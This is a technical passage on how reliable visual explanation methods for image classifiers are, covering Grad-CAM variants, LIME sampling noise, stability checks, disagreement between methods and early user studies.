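Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did the four-cell experiment with a full-sized network. They used a variant of VGG-16 whose final feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. They permanently set to zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the classifier. The remaining five rows draw on overlapping areas of the photograph that extend well below them, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, have no influence on the output.

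After training on ImageNet, this network ranked the right label first for 66.5% of photographs and in its top five for 87.0%. The same design without the blind zone reached 71.5% and 90.4%. So the network was a reasonably competent classifier, and any heat in the blind zone would be an error of the explanation method.

The test images showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one in the blind zone. The researchers spliced together 100 of them from ImageNet photographs and made another 100 with an image generator. For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the blind zone by the norm of the whole heatmap (a norm is the square root of the sum of squared values). The resulting percentages are therefore not shares of the total heat, and a completely uniform heatmap would score 49%.

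| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Spliced | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, counting strongly active cells more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | class score when the map is used to mask the photograph | 19.9% | 18.5% |
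| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score when the map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | weights tuned to maximise the score of the masked photograph | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | each cell by its own gradient | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure each feature map's effect by running the network again instead of using gradients. They still leaked nearly as much as Grad-CAM, because they too multiply each whole feature map by one number. A better estimate of that number can't fix the problem if the classifier treats different parts of the map differently. Eigen-CAM did about as badly as a uniform heatmap would.

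Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM produced a map that was blank over the lowest 61% of the image, when only 24% had no influence on the output. The other 37% affected the output through cells higher up in the grid. When the map is enlarged, the five working rows of cells cover roughly the top 80 rows of pixels, but they receive information from as far down as row 170. HiResCAM assigned the evidence to the right cells, but a cell's position only roughly indicates where its information came from. The same is true of Grad-CAM, so in this network a hot patch on either map could be caused by something 90 pixels below it.

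Ordinary networks don't have a severed band of weights, so these percentages don't measure how misleading a typical heatmap is. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on training. For a small network with random weights, one linear classifier layer and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in the blind half wherever the image isn't black. The weighted sum there is as likely to be positive as negative, and Grad-CAM drops the negative values, so the average is positive.

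### Newer variants and completeness

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course between Grad-CAM's single number per map and HiResCAM's separate number per cell. It uses only the few spatial patterns that account for most of the gradient. In the paper's measurements, the best single pattern captured 30–35% of the gradient's energy (its sum of squares). The uniform pattern that Grad-CAM assumes can't capture more than the best one, so Grad-CAM discards at least about two thirds of that energy.

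Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the methods at a single layer on brain scans, dividing the share of heat inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image. A uniform map would score 1. Grad-CAM scored 1.65, HiResCAM 2.02 and the new method 2.19. But the new method also discards most of the gradient, and they say it trades some fidelity to the class score for a more concentrated map.

All of these gradient methods give a feature map almost no weight once the class score has levelled off, a fault that Integrated Gradients was designed to correct. *Not All CAMs Are Complete* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) connects this fault to completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input. In the four-cell example, with an empty feature map as the baseline, the score changes by 1. HiResCAM's cells add up to 1, as completeness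 requires, but Grad-CAM's add up to 2.

Buono and colleagues look for the weights that minimise infidelity, the gap between the change in output that an explanation implies and the change that actually occurs when the input is altered. They prove that weights are optimal by this measure if and only if they satisfy completeness, so variants that only average the gradient over noisy copies of the image are not optimal. Their replacement, Expected Grad-CAM, accumulates gradients over altered inputs chosen with the data in mind. The user still has to choose how to alter the inputs, and that choice affects how detailed the map is. A viewer can't check completeness from the finished heatmap, because the software discards the totals when it drops negative values and rescales the rest.

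### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for "tiger cat" at successively earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the localisation got steadily worse, because early filters respond to local detail that isn't specific to a class. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with larger changes where the feature maps shrank.

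The drawback of the last layer is its coarse grid, which matters most for small targets. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest estimating beforehand how many cells the target covers by multiplying its share of the image by the number of cells in the layer. A tumour that fills 5% of a scan covers about 2.5 cells of a 7 by 7 grid but nearly 10 cells of a 14 by 14 grid. If the target covers fewer than about four cells, its chance alignment with the grid largely determines whether the hottest point lands inside it. In their experiments, the threshold was between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

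For targets below the threshold, they combine the last layer with an earlier, finer one. This raised the proportion of maps whose hottest point fell inside the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only one point for the largest. However, HiResCAM's guarantee no longer holds at an earlier layer, and on a ResNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can produce different maps there.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a guide to explaining models that analyze tissue slides, also advises choosing the layer carefully. It warns of a problem specific to pathology, where many models divide a slide into small pieces and pool the results. The pooling can weaken or distort the gradient and make the heatmap misleading.

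It's best to settle on a layer before looking at any heatmaps. Someone who tries several layers and keeps the heatmap that looks most sensible is selecting for plausibility.

### Reading the map

Like a LIME explanation, a heatmap explains the score for one class, so it means little without its class label. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

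The colours in each heatmap are relative to that map's own maximum. After rescaling, a map that peaks at 0.01 can look the same as one that peaks at 10, so red in one photograph can't be compared with red in another. Anyone comparing images should save the values from before the rescaling.

Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat to fool VGG-16. The network labelled the altered image "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, and assigned probabilities of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer" and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat.

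They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such attacks. That robustness is useful for finding the dog, but it is a warning to anyone trying to understand the prediction, because the "boxer" map doesn't show that the network had all but ruled out a boxer. This is partly because Grad-CAM uses the score before the softmax. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ means the airliner score was about 46 higher than the boxer score, and the boxer score may still have depended on the dog. The remedy is to print the class and its probability beside every map, and to start with the class the network predicted.

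Grad-CAM also locates the evidence in an image without identifying which feature the network used there. In the classifier of doctors and nurses, the heat on people's faces would have looked much the same if the network had used glasses or facial expression rather than gender.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by a pixel-level gradient map to add the missing detail. For "tiger cat", this brings out the stripes and pointed ears. Draelos and Carin caution that Guided Grad-CAM still produces convincing pictures when the network's trained weights are replaced by random ones, a test that plain Grad-CAM passes. The stripes may therefore appear because they are in the photograph, not because the network used them. It is safer to check what the network responded to by editing the highlighted region, for example by smoothing the stripes away, and running the network again.

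An area without colour may contain evidence against the class, since the ReLU removes negative values. To see some of that evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient and repeat the calculation. The new map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the new map for "cat" would highlight the dog.

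### Vision transformers

Using Grad-CAM on a vision transformer requires choosing a substitute for the feature maps. The standard model ViT-B/16 splits a photograph into 196 patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Another token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses only that one. The usual adaptation leaves out the class token, puts the 196 patch tokens back in their 14 by 14 arrangement, and treats the numbers at each position in the lists as one feature map.

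When a vision transformer classifies from its class token alone, the last layer's output, which is the usual choice for Grad-CAM, gives an almost blank heatmap. The classifier doesn't use the patch tokens from that output, so their gradient is zero. The user has to take the activations from the input of the last block or earlier, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible heatmaps for a single ViT-B/16 prediction. The user can pick any layer, any of six places within it, and either the class token's gradient or the average over the patches. In their example, a photograph of a terrier, some maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the maps that marked the dog.

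Few researchers report which version they used. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on one from earlier work. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. A transformer heatmap is reproducible only if its caption or the accompanying text gives the layer, the place within that layer, how the class token was treated and how the gradients were combined.

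*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image models and 1,000 photographs, using one fixed recipe for each network. The table gives the paper's results for Grad-CAM. The first measure is how often the hottest point fell inside a box around the object, and the second is the share of the heat inside the object's exact outline.

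| Network | Design | Peak in box | Heat in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | plain transformer | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B | attention within windows | 100% | 51% |
| PVT-v2 | attention over a reduced grid | 84% | 43% |
| MaxViT-S | local and global attention | 100% | 60% |
| MobileViT-v2 | part convolutional | 100% | 55% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 70% | 39% |
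| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 55% | 27% |
| Random map | | 61% | 18% |

The box test is easy to pass because the boxes are large and usually central. Even where the score is 100%, the maps have 40% or more of their heat outside the object. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's hottest point scored lower than a random point.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the poor results on EfficientViT to its linear attention, a way of mixing information that requires less computation and lets every cell draw on the whole image. They found that activity was spread much more evenly in its final feature maps than in Swin-B's. If each cell contains information from the whole image, the position of a hot cell no longer indicates where the evidence was. This is an extreme case of the displacement in the blind-zone network.

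These scores measure whether the heat falls on the object, so a faithful map of a model that relies on the background would also score badly. Still, they suggest that a method that works on one network design may not work on another. Across the eight networks, the rankings of the explanation methods on the box test had an average correlation of only 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

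## Checking that the explanation is stable

LIME can highlight different patches of the same photograph on two runs, and a Grad-CAM heatmap can change when the user picks another layer. Before interpreting either picture, the user should find out how much of it survives being recomputed. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Recompute the explanation with new random seeds and keep everything else fixed.
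2. Make a small change to the input that should not matter, such as brightening the photograph slightly or saving it again as a JPEG.
3. Switch to other reasonable settings, such as a different baseline for LIME or a neighbouring layer for Grad-CAM.
4. Explain the same prediction with another method.

After each step, the user measures how much the new explanation overlaps with the old one. It helps to vary the seed first. If two LIME runs that differ only in their seed share three of their top five superpixels, a change of baseline that also keeps three of the five is no evidence that the baseline matters.

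### Measuring the overlap

For short lists, the usual measure is the Jaccard index. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, define it as the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two top-five lists share three superpixels, they contain seven different superpixels between them, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Sharing four gives 0.67 and sharing two gives 0.25. Two lists drawn at random from 66 superpixels would average about 0.04, so 0.43 is far above chance, although two of the five highlighted superpixels have changed.

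The Jaccard index ignores order, and it penalises a swap between fifth and sixth place as heavily as the loss of the top item. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking instead:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of superpixels and d is the difference between a superpixel's ranks in the two runs. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its weakness is that unimportant superpixels count too. Suppose five of 66 superpixels matter and keep the same order in every run, while the other 61 have no effect and are ordered randomly. The correlation would average only about 0.2, although the highlighted picture never changes. The Jaccard index is therefore better for checking a picture of the top patches, and the rank correlation for checking a claim about the full ranking.

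For heatmaps, or for LIME runs with different superpixels, the user can compute the same ratio on the hottest 15% of pixels in each map. Image researchers call this ratio intersection over union.

None of these measures accounts for different patches showing the same thing. When two runs mark different patches of snow, as in the husky example, the overlap is zero, but both runs support the conclusion that the classifier relies on snow. So it is also worth writing down the conclusion after the first run and counting how many later runs support it.

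### Sampling noise in LIME

How much LIME's weights vary between runs can be estimated with a short calculation. When all n samples count equally, a superpixel's weight is, as before, the average output over the n/2 samples that show it minus the average over the n/2 that hide it. Let s be the residual spread, the standard deviation of the model's outputs around the surrogate's predictions. Each average has a squared standard error of s²/(n/2), and the two add up to 4s²/n, so

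standard error of a weight ≈ 2s/√n

With s = 0.2 and the default 1,000 samples, this is 0.013. The lion's seventh-largest coefficient in the earlier example was only 0.015.

Comparing two superpixels is harder, because both weights are noisy. The standard error of their difference is √2 times larger. If the true weights differ by Δ, making that gap equal to two standard errors takes

n ≈ 32 s²/Δ²

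samples. For s = 0.2 and Δ = 0.01, n is 12,800. With the default 1,000, LIME would put the two superpixels in the wrong order about 29% of the time. Running 12,800 samples would take nearly 40 minutes on the laptop that explained the lion in three.

The formula is also approximately correct for the package's default settings, where the unequal sample weights reduce the effective sample size by only around 4%. The user can estimate s by multiplying the standard deviation of the model's outputs by √(1 − R²). For example, if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the surrogate has an R² of 0.36, the estimate is 0.2.

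If superpixels have equal true weights, their order is random at any sample size, so it is better to present them as tied.

In practice, the stability of explanations ranges from good to poor. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images, with the superpixels fixed, and compared the rankings of the ten strongest superpixels using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. LIME averaged 0.889. Two variants that fill hidden patches with more realistic, generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so the added realism did not make the explanations more repeatable.

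Results were more mixed on scanned documents. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort pages into 16 types and then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They changed only how LIME divided the page. The table gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

| Division of the page | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
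| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |
| SLIC superpixels (a more compact kind) | 0.792 |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.933 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 cells | 0.975 |
| Text boxes plus a grid of 30 by 10 cells | 0.615 |

Finer divisions needed more samples before the rankings settled. The formula for n may explain this. If cutting the regions in half also halves the gaps between their weights, telling the weights apart takes four times as many samples. Quickshift's low score may also come partly from small regions of blank paper whose order did not matter.

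LIME's package uses randomness both to segment the image and to draw samples. According to its documentation, it picks a random segmentation seed unless the user sets one, so a plain rerun can change the superpixels as well as the samples. Fixing the segmentation seed and varying the sampling seed isolates the sampling noise. Fixing both seeds gives the same picture every time only because LIME repeats the same random draw, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is stable.

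Ten runs are a common choice. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes measuring how clearly the attributions of different features separate over repeated runs. Its estimates for LIME changed little with the number of runs, so a few reruns may be enough to judge stability, even if improving stability takes many more samples.

### Settings, and inputs that behave differently

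*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes three sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. Two are random sampling and the choice of settings. The third is that LIME can make the same model look sensible on one input and arbitrary on another.

Zhang and colleagues used artificial data with eight features to test the effect of LIME's settings. A decision tree divided the data into six groups using the first three features, and within each group three features determined the label. They trained a random forest, then ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group and recorded the top three features. LIME tended to choose the features that divided the data into groups, even where other features determined the label. For one case, they drew the samples from a region a tenth as wide, and LIME then found the three features that mattered locally, which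 the 100 runs at the original setting could not have revealed.

LIME's results differed between inputs when it explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" on every run. For another, it chose mostly uninformative words. A stability check on one convenient example therefore doesn't show that explanations of other inputs are stable.

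The baseline used to fill in hidden superpixels can affect an explanation as much as the random seed. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, tried black, white, red, blue, yellow and each superpixel's mean colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, explanations made with two of these baselines had the same most important superpixel less than 70% of the time.

### GLIME and the choice of distance

Tan and colleagues also reported a much more serious instability. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME's top-20 lists from different seeds had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples and the default bandwidth of 0.25. They traced this to the sample weights, which they write as

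π(z) = exp(−(number of hidden superpixels)/σ²)

where σ is the bandwidth. With 20 superpixels and σ = 0.25, a half-hidden photograph has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and hiding a single superpixel already reduces the weight to 10⁻⁷. The ridge penalty then dominates, as it does whenever the bandwidth is too narrow, and the ranking that remains is mostly noise.

This result depends on using Euclidean distance, which the formula assumes and which the appendix to *GLIME* confirms was explicitly selected for the experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended Euclidean distance for images in 2016, as SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* notes, but the package's default for images is cosine distance. Under cosine distance, a half-hidden photograph has a weight of 0.50, so the collapse doesn't happen. It does happen if someone switches the package to Euclidean distance and leaves the bandwidth at 0.25.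 Xplique, which uses Euclidean distance by default, includes a warning that a badly scaled bandwidth pushes all the similarities close to zero. The signs of this problem are coefficients near zero together with an R² near zero.

The experiments with σ = 5 are a better guide to how the default package behaves. With 40 superpixels, most samples in those experiments have weights around 0.45, and Tan and colleagues found that neither the weighting nor the penalty made much difference. At the widest bandwidth, their own version of LIME reached a top-20 Jaccard index of 0.66 with 1,024 samples, which means that about 16 of the 20 superpixels were shared. This moderate level of noise is to be expected from the calculation of standard errors.

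Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counts all samples equally, whereas LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 and then gives distant samples less weight. GLIME-Binomial converges to the same explanation as weighted LIME with far fewer samples. In one example with σ = 0.25 and 16,384 samples, it scored a perfect 1.00 and LIME scored 0.38.

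That perfect score is somewhat suspect. At σ = 0.25, the formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of 0.9999999. For a photograph of 50 superpixels, 16,384 such samples together would hide fewer than one superpixel on average. If the code followed the formula as printed, nearly every sample was the untouched photograph, and the explanation was stable because the samples had no variation to learn from. Sampling nearby is still sound, but it needs a bandwidth at which the samples differ from the original.

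Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the features instead of switching them off, so it needs no baseline. Its explanations show how the model reacts to small disturbances rather than to missing parts.

### Other remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to average several runs that use the same superpixels. The average of ten runs of 1,000 samples is about as precise as one run of 10,000, and the separate runs also show how much each weight varies. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene describe several more elaborate versions of LIME.

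| Version | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | adds samples until a statistical test finds the explanation settled | more running time |
| DLIME | uses a nearby cluster of training cases instead of random samples | access to training data, sometimes a worse local fit |
| BayLIME | combines the samples with prior knowledge | the prior partly determines the explanation |
| OptiLIME | tunes the bandwidth and the penalty to balance stability and fit | a change in the neighbourhood explained |
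| ALIME | uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs, to judge how similar samples are | training that network |

*ITL-LIME* (2025) compared some of them on tabular data. For one neural network, the Jaccard index over repeated runs was 0.79 for LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME. DLIME scored 1.00, as did the paper's own method, which also uses real cases instead of random ones. But a method with no randomness gets 1.00 automatically, whether or not its explanation is good.

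Before spending compute on a remedy, it may help to look at the samples. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) recommends plotting the model's output against the number of hidden superpixels. If nearly every half-hidden photograph gets a probability close to zero, the surrogate has hardly any variation to explain, and drawing more samples of the same kind is an inefficient way to find it. The paper instead spreads the samples more evenly.

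### Small changes to the input

A harmless change to the photograph is a fair test only if the model's prediction stays about the same, so the user should first check the predicted class and its probability. If the probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, the explanation should change too.

With LIME, noise in the image can alter the explanation even when the model's output doesn't change. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that noise affects how superpixels form, which changes the areas LIME marks as relevant. To test for this, the user can segment the original image once and apply the same superpixels to the noisy copies. If the explanation is then stable, the segmentation was the problem.

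Grad-CAM's grid causes a difficulty similar to that of LIME's superpixels. On a 224-pixel-wide photograph, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, so shifting the photograph by 16 pixels moves the object by half a cell. Some of the heat may move to the neighbouring cell while the rest stays where it was. The new map needs to be shifted back before it is compared with the old one, and a displacement smaller than a cell is weak evidence that the explanation is unstable.

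People can also manipulate explanations, so a stability check is weak protection when whoever supplied the model or image has a reason to mislead.

### Why Grad-CAM repeats exactly

Grad-CAM draws no random samples, so it gives the same heatmap every time for the same network, photograph, class and layer, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Rerunning it with a different random seed therefore doesn't test its stability. The check has to start with changing the input, changing the layer and, where possible, retraining the network.

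In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined how retraining affects heatmaps. They used six pretrained image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. For each network, they trained ten versions of the final layers, with different starting weights and different divisions of the data, and compared the heatmaps for about 138 test pictures.

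The networks that predicted the ratings well typically produced consistent maps across the ten versions, especially EfficientNetB3 and a network trained by a method called Barlow Twins. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted about equally well, as DenseNet161 and the Barlow Twins network did (their correlations with the human ratings were 0.63 and 0.62).

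The consistency within each network probably overstates how stable the explanations would be if the whole network were retrained. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the pretrained layers frozen, so all ten versions had identical feature maps and could differ only in how they used them. Retraining the whole network changes the feature maps as well. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) treats it as known that attribution maps vary with the training seed, because of random starting weights and data shuffling.

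Two networks can reach the same answer from different parts of a picture, and a faithful method should then give two different maps. A different map after retraining therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that any claim of stability must name both the model and the method. It cites a 2021 medical imaging study in which reproducibility across network designs was consistently low. When a hospital updates its software, heatmaps from the old version are therefore no evidence about the new one.

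### When methods disagree

The last step, trying another method, often produces the largest differences. Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared explanations of a ResNet-50 on thousands of images. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects, the intersection over union between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. At 0.4, two regions of equal size share 57% of their area.

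Krishna and colleagues drew attention to this "disagreement problem" in 2022, and the median rank correlations below 0.5 between six methods, mentioned earlier, come from their work. In their tests on four real-world datasets, LIME, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP) often gave conflicting explanations. They also studied how practitioners handle such conflicts and found, according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), that practitioners could not reliably resolve them. Comparing methods is nevertheless common. Six of the 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* had used gradient-based methods in addition to SHAP or LIME, mostly to get a different type of explanation or to compare the results.

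Sarpong and Commey think that many conflicts between explanation methods are not real contradictions, because the methods compute different quantities and should not be expected to agree. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use features of the same size, then comparing what each method assumes about missing features.

LIME and Grad-CAM fail these checks by default. LIME explains the class probability over partly hidden versions of the photograph and scores irregular patches called superpixels, while Grad-CAM explains the class score for the complete photograph on a coarse grid. Running LIME on the class score and averaging Grad-CAM's heatmap within each superpixel removes some of these differences, so that both top-five lists rank the same patches for the same output. Any remaining disagreement is more informative, though it may still arise because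 LIME uses partly hidden photographs and Grad-CAM uses the complete one.

*GRANITE* (2026) identifies two main reasons why explanation methods for tabular data disagree: the methods divide credit differently when features interact, and they make different assumptions about correlated features. In an artificial example, the methods agreed once the data had been split into regions without interactions or correlations. This suggests that disagreement can be used as a sign that the model is combining features near the case being explained.

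Agreement between explanation methods offers limited reassurance. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models), KernelSHAP and LIME on weather and credit data. It treats agreement as stronger evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that it is correct. Somani and Prasad likewise use agreement as a proxy for stability, not as ground truth.

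Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. LIME and KernelSHAP can both hide superpixels by filling them with the same mean colour, and then both can miss the same black tarantula. Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all highlighted the part of the image that the blind-zone network couldn't use, so three matching heatmaps from these methods are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

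### Stable and still wrong

Repeating an explanation reveals random error but not systematic error, which is the same in every run. Even with a million samples, a reader could not use LIME's picture to tell the model that needs both superpixels from the one that needs only one of them, no matter which. In the four-cell example, Grad-CAM would mark the unused cell every time.

Zhang and colleagues arguably put too much trust in LIME's consistency across runs. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two cases. Race, age and three measures of criminal history came up consistently, and the researchers called the explanations trustworthy partly for that reason. The consistency makes it unlikely that LIME picked these features because of sampling noise. But on their artificial data, LIME had also tended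 to pick the same features over many runs, and these were often not the ones that determined the label.

Many pages in the scanned document collection carry an identification code that reveals the document type, and classifiers are known to use it as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. When LIME used boxes around the printed text as its segments, it ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The SLIC rankings were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.79, so someone who checked only for stability could have accepted them and missed the shortcut.

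Telnoff and colleagues blame superpixels that merge the small code with the background. Splitting the code across several superpixels would also dilute its weight. In either case, more samples would have made the ranking more repeatable but would not have given the code a single superpixel of its own.

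## Judging explanations by eye and with users

A repeatable explanation is useful only if people learn something true from it. For both LIME and Grad-CAM, the first evidence that they do came from example pictures and small studies with students and crowd workers. Later studies separately measured three outcomes that the early ones tended to combine: whether people feel convinced, whether they can predict the model's output, and whether they make better decisions. Heatmaps often convince people, even when the model is wrong. The evidence for the other two outcomes is weaker and depends on what the viewer already knows.

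### The first studies of LIME

The best-known test of LIME used the husky and wolf classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained badly on purpose. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as a possible cue.

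| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and LIME probably caused most of it. But every student saw the explanations, so nobody can separate their effect from that of a second look at the same photographs. The study also had no reliable classifier for comparison, so a student who became suspicious of any classifier after seeing an explanation would have given the right answer. And the shortcut was easy to see and name, since 12 students had thought of it without help.

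In the second study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged which of the two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw up to six posts, with up to six important words marked for each classifier. The task had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the posts were either random or specially selected. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions, and they did better with LIME than with the simpler method.

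No group saw the posts without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. This suggests the raw text would not have been enough, but that experiment had different participants and a different task, so it is a poor substitute for a control group. Choosing the better classifier was also fairly easy, because the researchers had made it by removing words that would look absurd in an explanation.

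The third study is the most persuasive because it measured improvement in the classifier rather than people's opinions of it. Crowd workers looked at explanations from the worse newsgroup classifier and marked words that it should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process with new workers, for three rounds in all. Accuracy rose on the separate collection of web pages, which the workers had never seen. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so people with no training in machine learning made the classifier much better in about 11 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test whether people could have done as well with a plain list of each class's most common words.

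### The first studies of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues ran their user studies on Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level detail to the Grad-CAM heatmap, so the results may not apply to the heatmap alone.

The first study showed 43 crowd workers visualisations made from photographs containing exactly two kinds of object. Each visualisation was made for one of the two, and the workers had to say which. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, the pixel-level map on its own. Guessing would score 50%, so 61% is a modest success. The task measured only whether viewers could tell which class a visualisation was made for, so a drawing of a cat would pass regardless of what the network had used to recognise the cat.

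In the second study, which compared VGG-16 and AlexNet, 54 workers rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 points. The difference was already 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation alone, so Grad-CAM added only 0.27, even though Selvaraju and colleagues criticise Guided Backpropagation for producing nearly identical pictures whichever class it explains. Perhaps the workers preferred VGG-16 because its pictures were neater. The study can't rule this out, because VGG-16 was also the more accurate network. A better test would have included a less accurate network with neater pictures.

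Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with where people looked while answering questions about photographs. Over 1,374 questions, the average rank correlation was 0.136, which is low but above chance. Even a high correlation would have shown only that the maps were plausible, in the sense that they resembled human attention.

The doctor and nurse example involved no outside participants, but it is arguably better evidence of usefulness than either user study. The researchers formed a suspicion from the heatmaps, counted the men and women in the training pictures, changed the data and measured a gain in accuracy. They needed the heatmaps only to decide where to look, and the later steps didn't depend on anyone finding the heatmaps convincing.

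### How often researchers test with people

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only example explanations as evidence. Another 58% included some quantitative test, and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the method's intended field of use. The share of papers relying on examples alone fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

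A newer and much larger count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), gives a far lower figure. A database search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and the team could confirm human testing in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This is almost certainly an undercount. The search required "human" or "user" next to a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview" in the title or abstract, but the list did not include "study", so it would have missed an abstract that described its experiment only as a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%.

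They looked more closely at 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned some kind of human testing or feedback, and found that 109 had not tested the method on anyone. Of the other 128, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants did little more than judge whether an explanation seemed explainable, or compare it with an obviously bad alternative.

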